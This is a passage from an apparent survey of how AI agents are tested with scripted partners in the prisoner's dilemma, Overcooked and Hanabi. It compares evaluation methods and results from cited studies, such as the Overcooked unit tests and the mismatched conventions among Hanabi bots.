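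Their argument applies to scripts as much as to models, since a roster of scripts is also a population. Scripts remain available, but once developers withdraw the six models, new agents can't be scored against them. However, the population of models is closer to what a deployed agent will meet and, unlike a list of scripts, it can change in response to the agent's behaviour.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested models that changed partners every round and could see each new partner's record. The average dropped from 0.59 to 0.32, and to 0.23 when the models also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. In the usual test against scripts, the focal model keeps the same partner throughout, which makes direct reciprocity easy. A good result there is weak evidence of how an agent would deal with a series of strangers.

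Nearly all the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, defected in single-round games. In Affonso's study, the same model cooperated 32 per cent of the time in the final round of ten. The games differ, and Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so either that instruction or the nine earlier rounds could explain the difference.

The age of the models limits all these results. The newest models Affonso tested include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even the persona study, from October 2026, used older models such as GPT-5.2. Perrault and Wilder tested later models, but not in matches with scripts. Affonso's findings suggest that results from one generation of models may not hold for the next. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3, while OpenAI's smallest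 models became less cooperative.

### Partners that the model may already know

Language models' training text contains many accounts of Tit for Tat, often with advice to play the same way. A model that plays well against Tit for Tat may have worked out its partner's rule from the moves, or it may be repeating that advice. Both approaches earn the same score against a famous script, though they could earn different scores against an unfamiliar one.

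There is better evidence that models recognise the game than that they recognise particular scripts. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with letters in his prompts, but in his example replies, models still write that they will "cooperate" before giving the letter. Per thousand words of reasoning across the games, Claude Opus 4.6 used "cooperate" 8.2 times and GPT-5 Nano used "equilibrium" 2.7 times. Neutral letters prevent a model from choosing a move for its pleasant name, but they don't disguise a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Singh and colleagues made recognition even easier by naming the prisoner's dilemma in their prompts, as did Ye and colleagues.

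Tewolde and colleagues found that the models they tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma. They suspect that the game's simplicity or its frequency in training text may be the reason, but did not test which. The less familiar games in their study also differ in the number of players and moves, so poorer results in those games don't show how much familiarity matters.

Evaluators can test it by writing a new script that resembles a famous one. For example, a script that defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row makes the same moves as Tit for Tat if the focal model cooperates throughout. A model that treats this script as Tit for Tat will defect only in the last round and score 32 points. It could score 42 by alternating defection with cooperation and then defecting in both of the last two rounds.

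One match would not be enough, since a cautious model might not experiment and a considerate one might forgo the extra points. The evaluator could instead stop the match after a few rounds and ask the model to predict its partner's next move after each choice the model could make. If the model predicts famous scripts much better than obscure ones of similar complexity after equally informative histories, it is probably relying on memory. Changing the payoffs while keeping the game's structure, and using a story that doesn't mention prisoners, would make it harder for the model to rely on recall.

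A test can reasonably reward a model for recognizing well-known strategies, since a deployed agent may well meet partners that use them. But a score on five famous scripts doesn't show that the model can learn how an unfamiliar partner behaves.

### Partners that cannot talk

The scripts in these studies can only cooperate or defect. Language models can also make offers, explain a mistake, threaten, apologise or lie, but none of this affects Tit for Tat. Tests against these scripts therefore leave out much of what a language model could do to bring about cooperation, and some of the worst things it could do to a partner, such as breaking a promise.

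The results of Tewolde and colleagues suggest that richer interaction can matter a great deal. Models averaged 0.59 with plain repetition of the game. The average rose to 0.80 when they could first propose and vote on contracts that moved points between players depending on their actions. It was 0.70 with a mediator, an outside program that players can let choose for them according to a published plan. The models interacted through structured proposals and votes instead of free conversation, but a script that only cooperates or defects could not have taken part in either mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues point out that someone has to build a separate rule-based agent for each such mechanism, while a language model can read the new rules and play.

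An evaluator can give a script a few fixed messages to send. Tit for Tat could announce its rule before the first round, to test whether the focal model uses a true statement about its partner. A second script could make the same announcement but defect in every round, to test how soon the model stops acting on it. The two partners would differ only in how they play, which is hard to arrange when the partner is a language model. But if the focal model replied with a question or a counter-offer, neither script could answer, which would give the model good evidence that its partner was scripted.

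## Scripted cooks and behavioural tests in Overcooked

A scripted partner in the cooking game Overcooked needs a much longer rule than a script for the prisoner's dilemma, which only has to choose between two moves. The scripted cook has to fetch ingredients, find a free pot and get past the other cook. Because the cooks share one score, the test also has a different purpose, which is to find out whether the focal agent can work with a partner whose habits it has never seen.

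Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced the simplified version of the commercial video game that researchers use in 2019. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, a cook can move one square, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up an onion. In the basic version, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points and nothing else scores, so a score of 100 means five soups.

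### How a heuristic cook works

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, built a planner that has the usual parts of a scripted cook. At each step it goes through this routine:

1. It lists the open jobs, such as putting an onion in the pot or delivering a soup, in order of priority.
2. It guesses what the other cook is doing. If the other cook is carrying something useful, or could pick up a useful object in its field of view, the planner assumes that it will do that job and crosses the job off the list.
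3. It chooses a job. With a greedy setting, it takes the one with the highest priority, or the cheapest if two tie. Otherwise it looks for the cheapest way for the two cooks together to finish the first few jobs.
4. It plans a path to the job and takes the next action.
5. If it has been stuck for some time, it moves at random until it is free.

Without the last step, two planners that met in a narrow corridor could block each other for the rest of the game.

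Other settings make the planner more like a person. It can pause, wait after finishing a job as if thinking, or step aside when the cooks collide. Another setting, β, controls how strictly it follows the shortest path. In the usual form of this rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(−βc), where c is the number of steps the action wastes. With β = 1, an action that wastes one step is 37 per cent as likely as the best action. With β = 20 the planner almost never wastes a step, and with β = 0 it moves at random. In one version, Knott and colleagues fitted the numbers in the hand-written rule to records of people playing together, and the planner paused on about 60 per cent of time steps.

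A simpler cook can follow a fixed list of priorities. *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) includes one that, when holding something, tries to deliver, wash, plate, fill a pot or use a chopping board, in that order. The script controlled both cooks to set a reference score for AI models doing the same job, so it never partnered a model. It completed 21 per cent of orders, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 35 per cent, even though the script could read the true position of every station and the model had to work mainly from images. In kitchens where the cooks must pass food across a counter, the script completed only 8 per cent of orders and the model 58 per cent. Passing food comes last on the script's list, so this weakness was predictable. If an evaluator used the script as a partner in such a kitchen, a capable focal agent could score badly because of its partner.

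People are also less regular than planners. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) recorded 225 games by 15 people in a version of Overcooked and found that the players often acted substantially differently from a planner. Many plans earn about the same score, so a planner that always picks the same one represents only a few of the cooks an agent might meet.

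### Unit tests for partner behaviour

Knott and colleagues first tried pairing their agents with people, but the players differed so much that reliable results would have needed a huge sample. They turned to unit testing, in which a programmer runs software on a chosen input and checks the output. In their version, they put the agent being tested in a hand-built situation and check whether, within a time limit, it does what any sensible cook would do.

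| Category | Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on the counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it on the counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Carry on as normal |
| State | The counters hold an unusual number of objects | Carry on as normal |
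| Partner | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
| Partner | The agent is in the way of a partner who insists on delivering a soup | Move aside |
| Partner and memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |
| Partner and memory | The partner moves at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

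The right response is roughly the same for any partner in the state tests, but depends on what the partner is doing in the partner tests. The memory tests add a difficulty because an agent can't tell from a single moment that its partner has stopped playing.

The researchers wrote several versions of each situation with slightly different starting positions, since a trained agent may react to details that should not matter. They ran 50 trials and scored the agent by the share it passed. If an agent's true pass rate on a test is 50 per cent, its score will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, so small differences on a single test could easily be due to chance.

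No trained agent scored above 65 per cent. To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues ran their planner with its most capable settings. It passed 86 per cent of the state tests, 95 per cent of the partner tests and 75 per cent of the memory tests. This shows the tests are passable, but the same team wrote the planner and the tests, so both reflect the same idea of sensible cooking.

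The 75 per cent is surprising because the planner remembers nothing about its partner and uses the past only to detect when it is stuck. The trained agents had memory but did worse. A cook that does the most urgent task, regardless of whose task it is, will take over from a motionless partner without recognising that the partner has stopped. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent has identified its partner's type.

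### When test scores and rewards disagree

Average reward can hide large differences in how agents handle unusual situations. Knott and colleagues measured average reward by pairing agents with 20 partners, half of them versions of the planner with different settings and half neural networks trained to imitate people. They evaluated the best imitation networks and the planner fitted to human play with both the behavioural tests and these 20 partners.

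| Cook | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human play | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planner passed almost four times as many state tests as the imitator but earned less than a third of a soup more per game, because in ordinary games an imitator seldom reaches the situations it can't handle.

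Test results and average reward can move in opposite directions. Knott and colleagues trained some agents on games that started from positions people had reached while playing each other, instead of from the same position every time. These agents did better in nearly every category of test, but their average reward stayed about the same if they had trained with imitators and fell if they had trained with planners. An evaluator who looked only at reward would have rejected this change, even though it made the agents more robust.

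Agents trained with ten imitators and ten planners earned clearly more reward than agents trained with 20 imitators, but their test scores were about the same. The researchers think the first group probably earned more because the roster was also half imitators and half planners. The whole gain came from one of the four kitchens, which has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time.

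The tests are also narrow in scope, because Knott and colleagues dropped situations that had no single right answer. For instance, if the team needs both an onion and a dish and the partner's hands are empty, the agent could sensibly fetch either. Two competent cooks are most likely to make clashing choices in such situations. The researchers suggest accepting any of several reasonable responses, which would allow the tests to include these situations. They also warn that an agent could pass every test and still fail in a situation that nobody thought of. New tests can come from watching agents play, as some of theirs did.

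### Why a saboteur makes a poor partner

Testers in many fields look for weaknesses by letting an adversary search for the most damaging inputs. In Overcooked, an adversary that controls the partner can easily win by standing at the serving counter for the whole game. This blocks every soup delivery, so every focal agent scores 0.

A cook who blocks the serving counter can't be used to compare agents, because none of them can earn a reward alongside it. Always Defect, the harshest script in the prisoner's dilemma, still separates agents that protect themselves from those that don't. Knott and colleagues note that the blocking cook would also be useless as a training partner, because an agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. Limiting what the cook can do would avoid this, but a limited adversary may not resemble any real person.

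A difficult partner is therefore informative only if a good agent can still succeed. The unit tests are designed to meet this condition. When the partner blocks the onion dispenser, there is an onion on a counter, and when the partner stands still, the agent can do the work alone. In a kitchen where a wall separates the cooks and neither can finish a dish alone, a motionless partner would be as uninformative as the saboteur.

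### Cooks with strong preferences

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) wrote scripts for cooks with fixed habits, which can make them awkward partners without making them hostile. Some keep putting onions in pots, or tomatoes if the kitchen has them. Others scatter onions or dishes over the counters. A third kind spends half its time filling pots and half delivering soup. When a cook can't follow its habit, it walks to a random empty square.

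The researchers used these scripts to compare four ways of training an agent. Each method creates a pool of 36 partners, then trains the agent to work with all of them. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) fills the pool with agents that learned by playing with their own training partners, along with earlier, less skilled versions of those agents. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) and TrajDiv do much the same but also reward variety in the pool. The researchers' own method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), trains half of the pool to pursue secret, randomly drawn rewards for events such as picking up a tomato or putting an onion in a pot.

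The largest difference came in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Onion and tomato soups earn the same there, but the tomatoes are further away and a mixed soup earns nothing. With the script that keeps putting tomatoes in pots, the HSP agent scored 278, or about 14 soups. The other three scored between 16 and 23, about one soup. All of their training partners had settled on onions, so the agents added onions to pots that already held tomatoes. With the script that also spends half its time delivering, HSP scored 235 and the others scored between 165 and 180. This modest change to the script cut the ratio of HSP's score to the next-best score from about 12 to 1.3.

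Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 people, 12 for each of five kitchens. The participants first played freely with the four agents and ranked them, then played 24 games in which they tried to score as many points as possible. The next table shows the results, averaged over two scripts in each kitchen and over both player positions.

| Kitchen | HSP with scripts | Best other method with scripts | HSP with people | Best other method with people |
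|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 338 | 316 (FCP) | 327 | 330 (FCP) |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 112 (MEP and TrajDiv) | 187 | 188 (MEP) |
| Counter Circuit | 93 | 71 (MEP) | 157 | 136 (MEP) |
| Distant Tomato | 256 | 100 (MEP) | 319 | 336 (FCP) |
| Many Orders | 321 | 306 (FCP) | 383 | 324 (TrajDiv) |

HSP came first with the scripts in all five kitchens but came first with people in only two. In Distant Tomato, where it had its biggest lead with the scripts, it came last of the four with people. Scores there varied by about 60 to 80 points from game to game, so the order with people may be chance, but a lead as large as the one with the scripts would have been obvious. The average for Asymmetric Advantages is also doubtful, because the published results list the same score and spread for HSP and TrajDiv in one position, which may be a copying error.

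The instructions probably explain much of the gap in Distant Tomato. Cooking onions is the best strategy there, so people who wanted points had good reason to use it. When they preferred onions, all four agents scored between 325 and 344. The tomato script tests a situation that these people may seldom have created. It did identify a real difference, though, since only the HSP agents ever correctly added a tomato to a pot with tomatoes in it, about 1.4 times a game on average.

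The scripts were better at predicting which partner people liked. In the free-play stage, participants preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they put MEP first, so the scripts predicted the favourite correctly in four of the five kitchens. People may behave more like a cook with an odd habit when they are exploring, and adapt to whatever the agent does when they are trying to score. The researchers also slowed the agents down for the human games, so the scores with scripts and with people come from slightly different conditions.

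The choice of scripts may have favoured HSP. Yu and colleagues checked that the scripts behaved differently from every partner in HSP's pool, but HSP's training already covered the general idea of a cook with a favourite event. HSP draws secret rewards for such events, and a large reward for placing tomatoes would produce a cook who keeps putting tomatoes in pots, much like the script. A script with a different sort of oddity, such as forgetting what it was doing, would have been a more independent test.

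Raw scores are also hard to compare between scripts. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored 79 with the scripted cook that scatters dishes, which might reflect poor play or be close to the best score possible with that partner. JaxAHT, a newer test suite with its own heuristic cooks, normalises its scores for this reason.

### Unfamiliar kitchens or failed coordination

An agent that fails with the dish-scattering cook may be bad at working with others, or it may never have seen a counter full of dishes. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that most failures with new partners in Overcooked happen because the agent meets situations it didn't see in training. They trained ten agents separately and compared each agent's score with its training partner (self-play) to its score with agents from the other runs (cross-play).

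They then trained ten more agents on a wider range of starting positions. They let the agents play with one another, saved every tenth position, and started later training games from the saved positions. The agents still trained only in self-play, so they had no chance to develop shared habits. In two of the five kitchens, ordinary agents already did about as well in cross-play as in self-play. The table shows the other three.

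| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary | Cross-play, ordinary | Self-play, wider starts | Cross-play, wider starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores rose sharply in all three kitchens, and no pairing still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is not a suitable test of coordination with strangers. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where a wider range of starts cut the gap between self-play and cross-play scores by 87 per cent. It cut the gap by 58 per cent in Counter Circuit and only 40 per cent in Coordination Ring, partly because self-play scores also rose.

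The remaining difficulty in Coordination Ring may be a real coordination problem, because the cooks walk around a loop and have to agree whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise. Yu and colleagues' participants named blocking as the most annoying thing about that kitchen. The saved positions also came from games between the same ten agents that later played one another, so the agents had practised in situations that their future partners tended to create. A script written by somebody else might still have put them in unfamiliar situations.

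A toy game from the same study shows that training with a simple scripted partner can prevent this kind of failure. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. Bob can always identify the animal by whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Pairs that trained together did badly with new partners because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

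Evaluators can use unit tests to separate the two explanations. They could give the focal agent a counter full of dishes, first with an ordinary partner and then with the partner who put the dishes there. An agent that fails both times has trouble with the kitchen. If it fails only the second time, the partner's behaviour is the more likely cause.

Gessler and colleagues also designed kitchens in which agents need more than experience of many positions. In some, only one cook can see which recipe to make and has to let the other know. In the simplest of these, agents trained from a wider range of starting positions averaged 156 points in self-play and −17 in cross-play (incorrect dishes can lose points). Separately trained pairs had invented different private signals, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter.

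In another new kitchen, the cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot. A wider range of starting states raised the cross-play score there from 36 to 112, though self-play stayed at about 170. Gessler and colleagues used no scripted partners in their kitchens, but a script would suit this one. It could read the recipe, add the first correct ingredient and wait, and the evaluator could check whether the focal agent added the next one.

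### Partners that adapt

Yu and colleagues' scripted cooks keep their habits whatever the other cook does. People usually adjust, and an agent that works well with a fixed partner may have trouble with one that is also trying to adjust to it. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a version of Overcooked and in a foraging game. In the foraging game, two agents move around a grid with three kinds of food. They can collect an item only if both stand next to it and load it in the same time step, and the game ends when they collect one.

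The fixed partners in both games are scripts. The foraging game has three, one for each kind of food. Each takes the shortest path to its own kind, tries to load it and ignores the rest. The adaptive partners are neural networks that trained with the three scripts and can collect any kind of food.

The researchers compared NestRL, which trains an agent with adaptive partners, with four existing methods that they trained with the scripts.

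| Method | Success with the scripts | Success with new adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 94% | 86% |
| Generalist | 95% | 58% |
| LILI | 95% | 50% |
| LIAM | 94% | 46% |
| LIAMX | 93% | 38% |

The five methods differ by at most 2 percentage points with the scripts and by up to 48 with adaptive partners. An evaluator who used only the scripts would have had no reason to prefer any one method.

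The difference doesn't show up in tests with the scripts because the scripts never change their plans. The best response to such a partner is to wait, see where it is going and follow. The adaptive partners learned to do this from the same scripts. In the cooking game, they settled on a recipe after the script did in 85.5 per cent of the games in which the pair put an ingredient on the plate. Two agents that have both learned to follow can end up waiting for each other. The NestRL agent trained with followers and learned to lead. It settled on a recipe first in 79.6 per cent of such games, compared with 23 to 46 per cent for the existing methods.

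Part of the contrast in the table comes from familiarity. The four existing methods had trained with the scripts but not with the adaptive partners. The adaptive partners were also new to NestRL, but it had trained with others produced by the same process. Still, NestRL scored 94 per cent with scripts it had not trained with, so its skill carried over from adaptive partners to scripted ones.

A language model that had trained with neither kind of partner gives a cleaner comparison. Biswas and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 play the cooking game by choosing high-level actions, such as picking up an ingredient. It succeeded in every game with the scripts and in 89 per cent of games with adaptive partners that could make all three recipes. In a larger kitchen, where each adaptive partner could make only two of six recipes, its success rate fell to 33 per cent. The rate rose from 16 per cent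 in the first game with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth, which suggests the model was slowly learning what its partner could do. A script reveals its recipe as soon as it starts to cook, so the model did not need several games to learn it.

Tests with adaptive partners also predicted results with people better than tests with scripts did. In the cooking game, the existing methods succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with scripts. PACE, the strongest of them, succeeded 56 per cent of the time with adaptive partners and 52 per cent with 25 human participants. NestRL's rates were 82 per cent with adaptive partners and 80 per cent with people. Testing with scripts alone would have greatly overstated how well PACE works with people, but two agents are too few to show that adaptive partners are better predictors in general.

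A scripted partner can, however, respond to what its partner does, as Tit for Tat shows. Biswas and colleagues did not test a cook of this kind, but one could be written to wait for its partner to pick up an ingredient and then make whichever recipe uses it. An agent that had only learned to follow would get stuck with this cook, because each would wait for the other. The evaluator could see the reason in the script's rule, which nobody can do with a trained partner.

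## Rule-based bots in the card game Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. A team does well only if its members interpret one another's hints correctly, so two competent players can fail if they read the same hint differently.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight shared tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. The team gets a token back when a player discards a card or finishes a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and it scores zero if it loses all three.

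Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a partner points out a 2 when only some of the 2s can be played, most people assume that this one can. Experienced players use elaborate conventions, which are shared ways of interpreting hints. In a "finesse", a player hints at a 2 whose matching 1 has not been played. The next player sees that the hint would cause a mistake, concludes that they must be holding the missing 1, and plays it before the 2 is played.

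### A bot as an ordered list of rules

Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, wrote a collection of bots in one format, some of them copied from earlier research. Each bot is an ordered list of rules, and on its turn it follows the first rule that applies. Their best bot, Piers, has nine:

1. If the deck is empty and the team has more than one life, play the card most likely to fit.
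2. Play a card that is certain to fit.
3. If the team has more than one life, play the card most likely to fit, provided the chance is at least 60 per cent.
4. Give a hint about a useful card.
5. If fewer than four tokens are left, give a hint that shows the next player a card they can safely discard.
6. Discard a card known to be unplayable.
7. Discard the oldest card.
8. Give a random hint.
9. Discard a random card.

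Suppose Piers is in the middle of a two-player game with all three lives left. Every stack has its 1 except yellow, which is empty. Piers has been told that its second card is a 2, but not which colour, and has had no hints about its other cards. Its partner holds a red 2, and the other nine 2s are out of sight.

Rule 1 doesn't apply because the deck still has cards. Rule 2 doesn't apply because the card could be a yellow 2. Seven of the nine unseen 2s would be playable, a chance of 78 per cent, so rule 3 applies and Piers plays the card. IGGI, a more cautious bot from the same collection, has no such rule and would instead tell its partner about the red 2.

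Neither bot infers why its partner pointed out the 2. Both prioritize hints about useful cards, but they use only the literal information in the hints they receive. Two copies of IGGI may therefore need two hints to play a card that two people could play after one.

Piers never uses rule 9. Rule 7 discards a card whenever discarding is allowed. When it isn't, the team has all eight tokens, so rule 8 can give a hint.

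A short description of a bot can leave out details that affect its score. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, rewrote seven of these bots in another programming language and found that similar rules differed in how they broke ties and whether they accounted for cards visible elsewhere. Most scores changed by about a point or less, but the bot VDB, playing with a copy of itself, scored 13.39 in the old version and 16.12 in the new one.

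The scoring rule also affects results, mainly for reckless bots. Walton-Rivers and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing all three lives, while Canaan and colleagues gave it zero. In two-player games with the same seven types of partner, Piers averaged 11.91 in the first study and 11.50 in the second. Flawed, a deliberately bad bot that plays any card with at least a 25 per cent chance of being playable, averaged 3.52 in the first and 0.07 in the second.

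Flawed can still be a useful test partner, because it plays better if its partner gives it enough information. Walton-Rivers and colleagues built a planning agent that used a copy of each partner's program to predict that partner's moves. With Flawed, this agent averaged 4.82 points, compared with 3.26 for the next best agent. The planning agent was also the best overall in games with three, four or five players, though it did poorly with two.

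### High scores that depend on a shared convention

Some hand-written bots rely much more on conventions. SmartBot, by the programmer Arthur O'Dwyer, keeps track of what past hints imply about each card and uses conventions common among human players. In two-player games, it averages 23.0 points when paired with a copy of itself, compared with about 17 for Piers.

Hat-guessing bots, named after a logic puzzle, use hints as a code. In a simplified version for four players, each hand is assigned a number from 0 to 3 for which of its four cards to play. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the other three hands, divides by 4 and signals the remainder through the choice of hint. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 1, the total is 6 and the remainder is 2. The first of the three players can see the hands numbered 3 and 1, which add up to 4 and leave no remainder, so the first player's own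 number must be 2. The other two do the same calculation, so all three learn which card to play from one hint.

*Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports that bots of this kind average over 24 points with three or more players. One such bot averages 19.5 in two-player games, where a hint can inform only one person.

The hat-guessing code does harm if a partner doesn't use it. The bot would decode an ordinary hint as a number and might play whichever card that number picked out. This misreading would leave it worse off than ignoring the hint. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

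Even bots with less unusual conventions can play badly together. Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022), in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, paired four hand-written bots and ran 1,000 games for each combination. The average scores in the table differ slightly depending on which bot takes which role.

| | Holmesbot | Valuebot | IGGI | Piers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Holmesbot** | 15.76 | 17.44 | 1.96 | 0.32 |
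| **Valuebot** | 17.49 | 18.50 | 3.58 | 0.99 |
| **IGGI** | 2.06 | 4.21 | 16.97 | 12.75 |
| **Piers** | 0.37 | 1.17 | 13.24 | 17.17 |

All four bots play competently with copies of themselves, but they form two families that play very poorly together. Piers does even worse than IGGI with the other family, possibly because its fifth rule hints at cards that are safe to discard. A partner that treats every hint as a signal to play would play such a card and lose a life.

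Holmesbot would seem hopeless to an evaluator who used only Piers and IGGI as partners, but good to one who used only Valuebot. Scores also depend on the version of each bot. IGGI and Piers average about 13 together in this table, but 16.85 in Canaan and colleagues' study.

### Agents trained with and without the bots

Canaan and colleagues mainly asked whether a learning agent could work with bots it had not encountered before. They trained five agents separately through self-play using Rainbow, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Different runs of Rainbow tend to learn compatible strategies, and any two of the five agents scored between 18.3 and 19.3 together. This suggested that the agents might not depend on private conventions.

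They nevertheless did badly with the bots. The researchers then trained new agents with one bot each, and another with all seven. The table leaves out the agents trained with Flawed and with a bot that moves at random.

| Training partner | Score with training partner | Average with all seven bots | Score with own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy (five agents) | 17.8 to 19.2 | 3.7 to 4.7 | 17.8 to 19.2 |
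| IGGI | 11.01 | 4.03 | 0.37 |
| Outer | 8.42 | 4.97 | 0.37 |
| Internal | 9.27 | 6.91 | 3.91 |
| VDB | 15.92 | 8.05 | 1.68 |
| Piers | 15.21 | 7.52 | 4.17 |
| All seven bots | 10.38 | 10.38 | 5.62 |

The averages with all seven bots are low partly because Flawed and the random bot score almost nothing with any partner. The seven bots average 10.39 when each plays with a copy of itself, so the agent trained with all of them did about as well as could be expected. An evaluator using these bots would have judged the agent a good partner, but it scored only 5.62 with its own copy.

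Canaan and colleagues suggest why agents trained with IGGI or Outer did worst when paired with copies of themselves. Those two bots play a card only when they are certain that it fits, so a misleading hint does no immediate harm. The bots also usually hint at playable cards, so an agent can learn to treat every hint it receives as a sign that a card is playable, without learning to give such hints itself. When two copies of the agent play together, they mislead each other into losing lives.

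VDB, which takes some risks, was a better training partner than IGGI. The agent trained with VDB scored 14.91 when paired with IGGI, while the one trained with IGGI scored only 11.01. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, again found that most agents played well only with partners they had trained with, though training with one bot produced a much more general policy.

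The experiment is limited evidence about learning agents in general. The agents trained with bots had less training than the self-play agents, and the researchers trained only one agent for each bot. The agents' input also contained no moves before the most recent one, so they had little chance to recognise a partner by its earlier play. But the results show that agents from separate runs of one algorithm can play well together without playing well with other partners, and that success with seven scripted bots can reflect overfitting to them.

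### Recognising a partner during the game

An agent with a longer memory could try to identify its partner and adapt. Canaan and colleagues used an evolutionary search to build three collections of about 310 rule-based bots each. The search was designed to find good bots that differed in how often they gave hints and how much information they had about a card before playing it. Anyone can generate a new collection with the same method, so the researchers see it as a compromise between a public roster, which developers can overfit to, and a secret one, which makes results hard to reproduce.

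They then built an agent that estimated these two traits in its partner and chose a response to match. Given the correct traits, the agent averaged 12.72 points across all three collections, compared with 12.04 for a fixed strategy that ignored the partner's type. When it had to estimate the traits during play, it averaged 10.35, worse than the fixed strategy. A bot's traits depend partly on the hints it receives, so the agent's own play altered the traits it was trying to estimate.

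Zand and colleagues had more success by checking individual moves. Their agent starts with a set of complete policies and assumes that its partner uses one of them. After each of the partner's moves, it guesses its own hidden hand and then which policy would have made that move given that hand. It removes any policy that would almost never have made the move, and it plays the policy it has guessed most often. If the set contains hand-written bots, the agent can run their rules to see what they would have done.

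The researchers tested this with the four bots from the earlier table and three learned agents, two trained with an algorithm called MAPPO and one with Rainbow. They ran one experiment with the partner's policy in the agent's set and another with it removed. The last column shows the best average score that any single remaining policy achieves with that partner.

| Partner | Partner's policy in the set | Partner's policy removed | Best remaining policy |
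|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO 1 | 22.96 | 10.44 | 16.41 |
| MAPPO 2 | 21.74 | 11.90 | 15.66 |
| Rainbow | 19.98 | 11.36 | 16.30 |
| IGGI | 16.09 | 10.03 | 13.24 |
| Piers | 16.35 | 9.92 | 12.75 |
| Holmesbot | 13.79 | 13.31 | 17.49 |
| Valuebot | 16.10 | 14.28 | 17.44 |

Scores fell by roughly 40 to 55 per cent for five of the partners but by only 3 per cent for Holmesbot and 11 per cent for Valuebot. Those two bots are closely related, so removing one left the agent with a good substitute. The result is weak evidence of how the agent would cope with an unfamiliar convention.

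A harder test would remove both relatives from the agent's set of policies. The best remaining policy for either bot would then be IGGI, which averages about 2 points with Holmesbot and about 4 with Valuebot. Correct inference would not have helped much, because the agent can only choose among the policies it has. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma when near-copies are split between training and test sets, and here the published scores show how large the effect could be.

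Zand and colleagues assume that the best response to any policy is a copy of it. Their results contradict this for Holmesbot, which averages 15.76 with a copy of itself and about 17.5 with Valuebot. An agent that mistook Holmesbot for Valuebot, and therefore copied Valuebot, would tend to score higher than one that identified Holmesbot correctly.

### What people prefer

People who play Hanabi also use conventions, so a bot that relies heavily on conventions may play better with them than with other bots. Pairs of people average about 17 points on a popular website, and by 2021 the best average for a rule-based bot playing with people was 15, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

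*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) compared SmartBot with Other-Play, a learned agent designed to work with unfamiliar partners. Each of 29 adults played three games with one agent and three with the other, without being told which was which. About half played with SmartBot first. Participants answered questions after each game and compared the two agents at the end.

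Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Of eight direct comparisons, only the one about mental workload showed no clear preference. The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced were especially negative about Other-Play.

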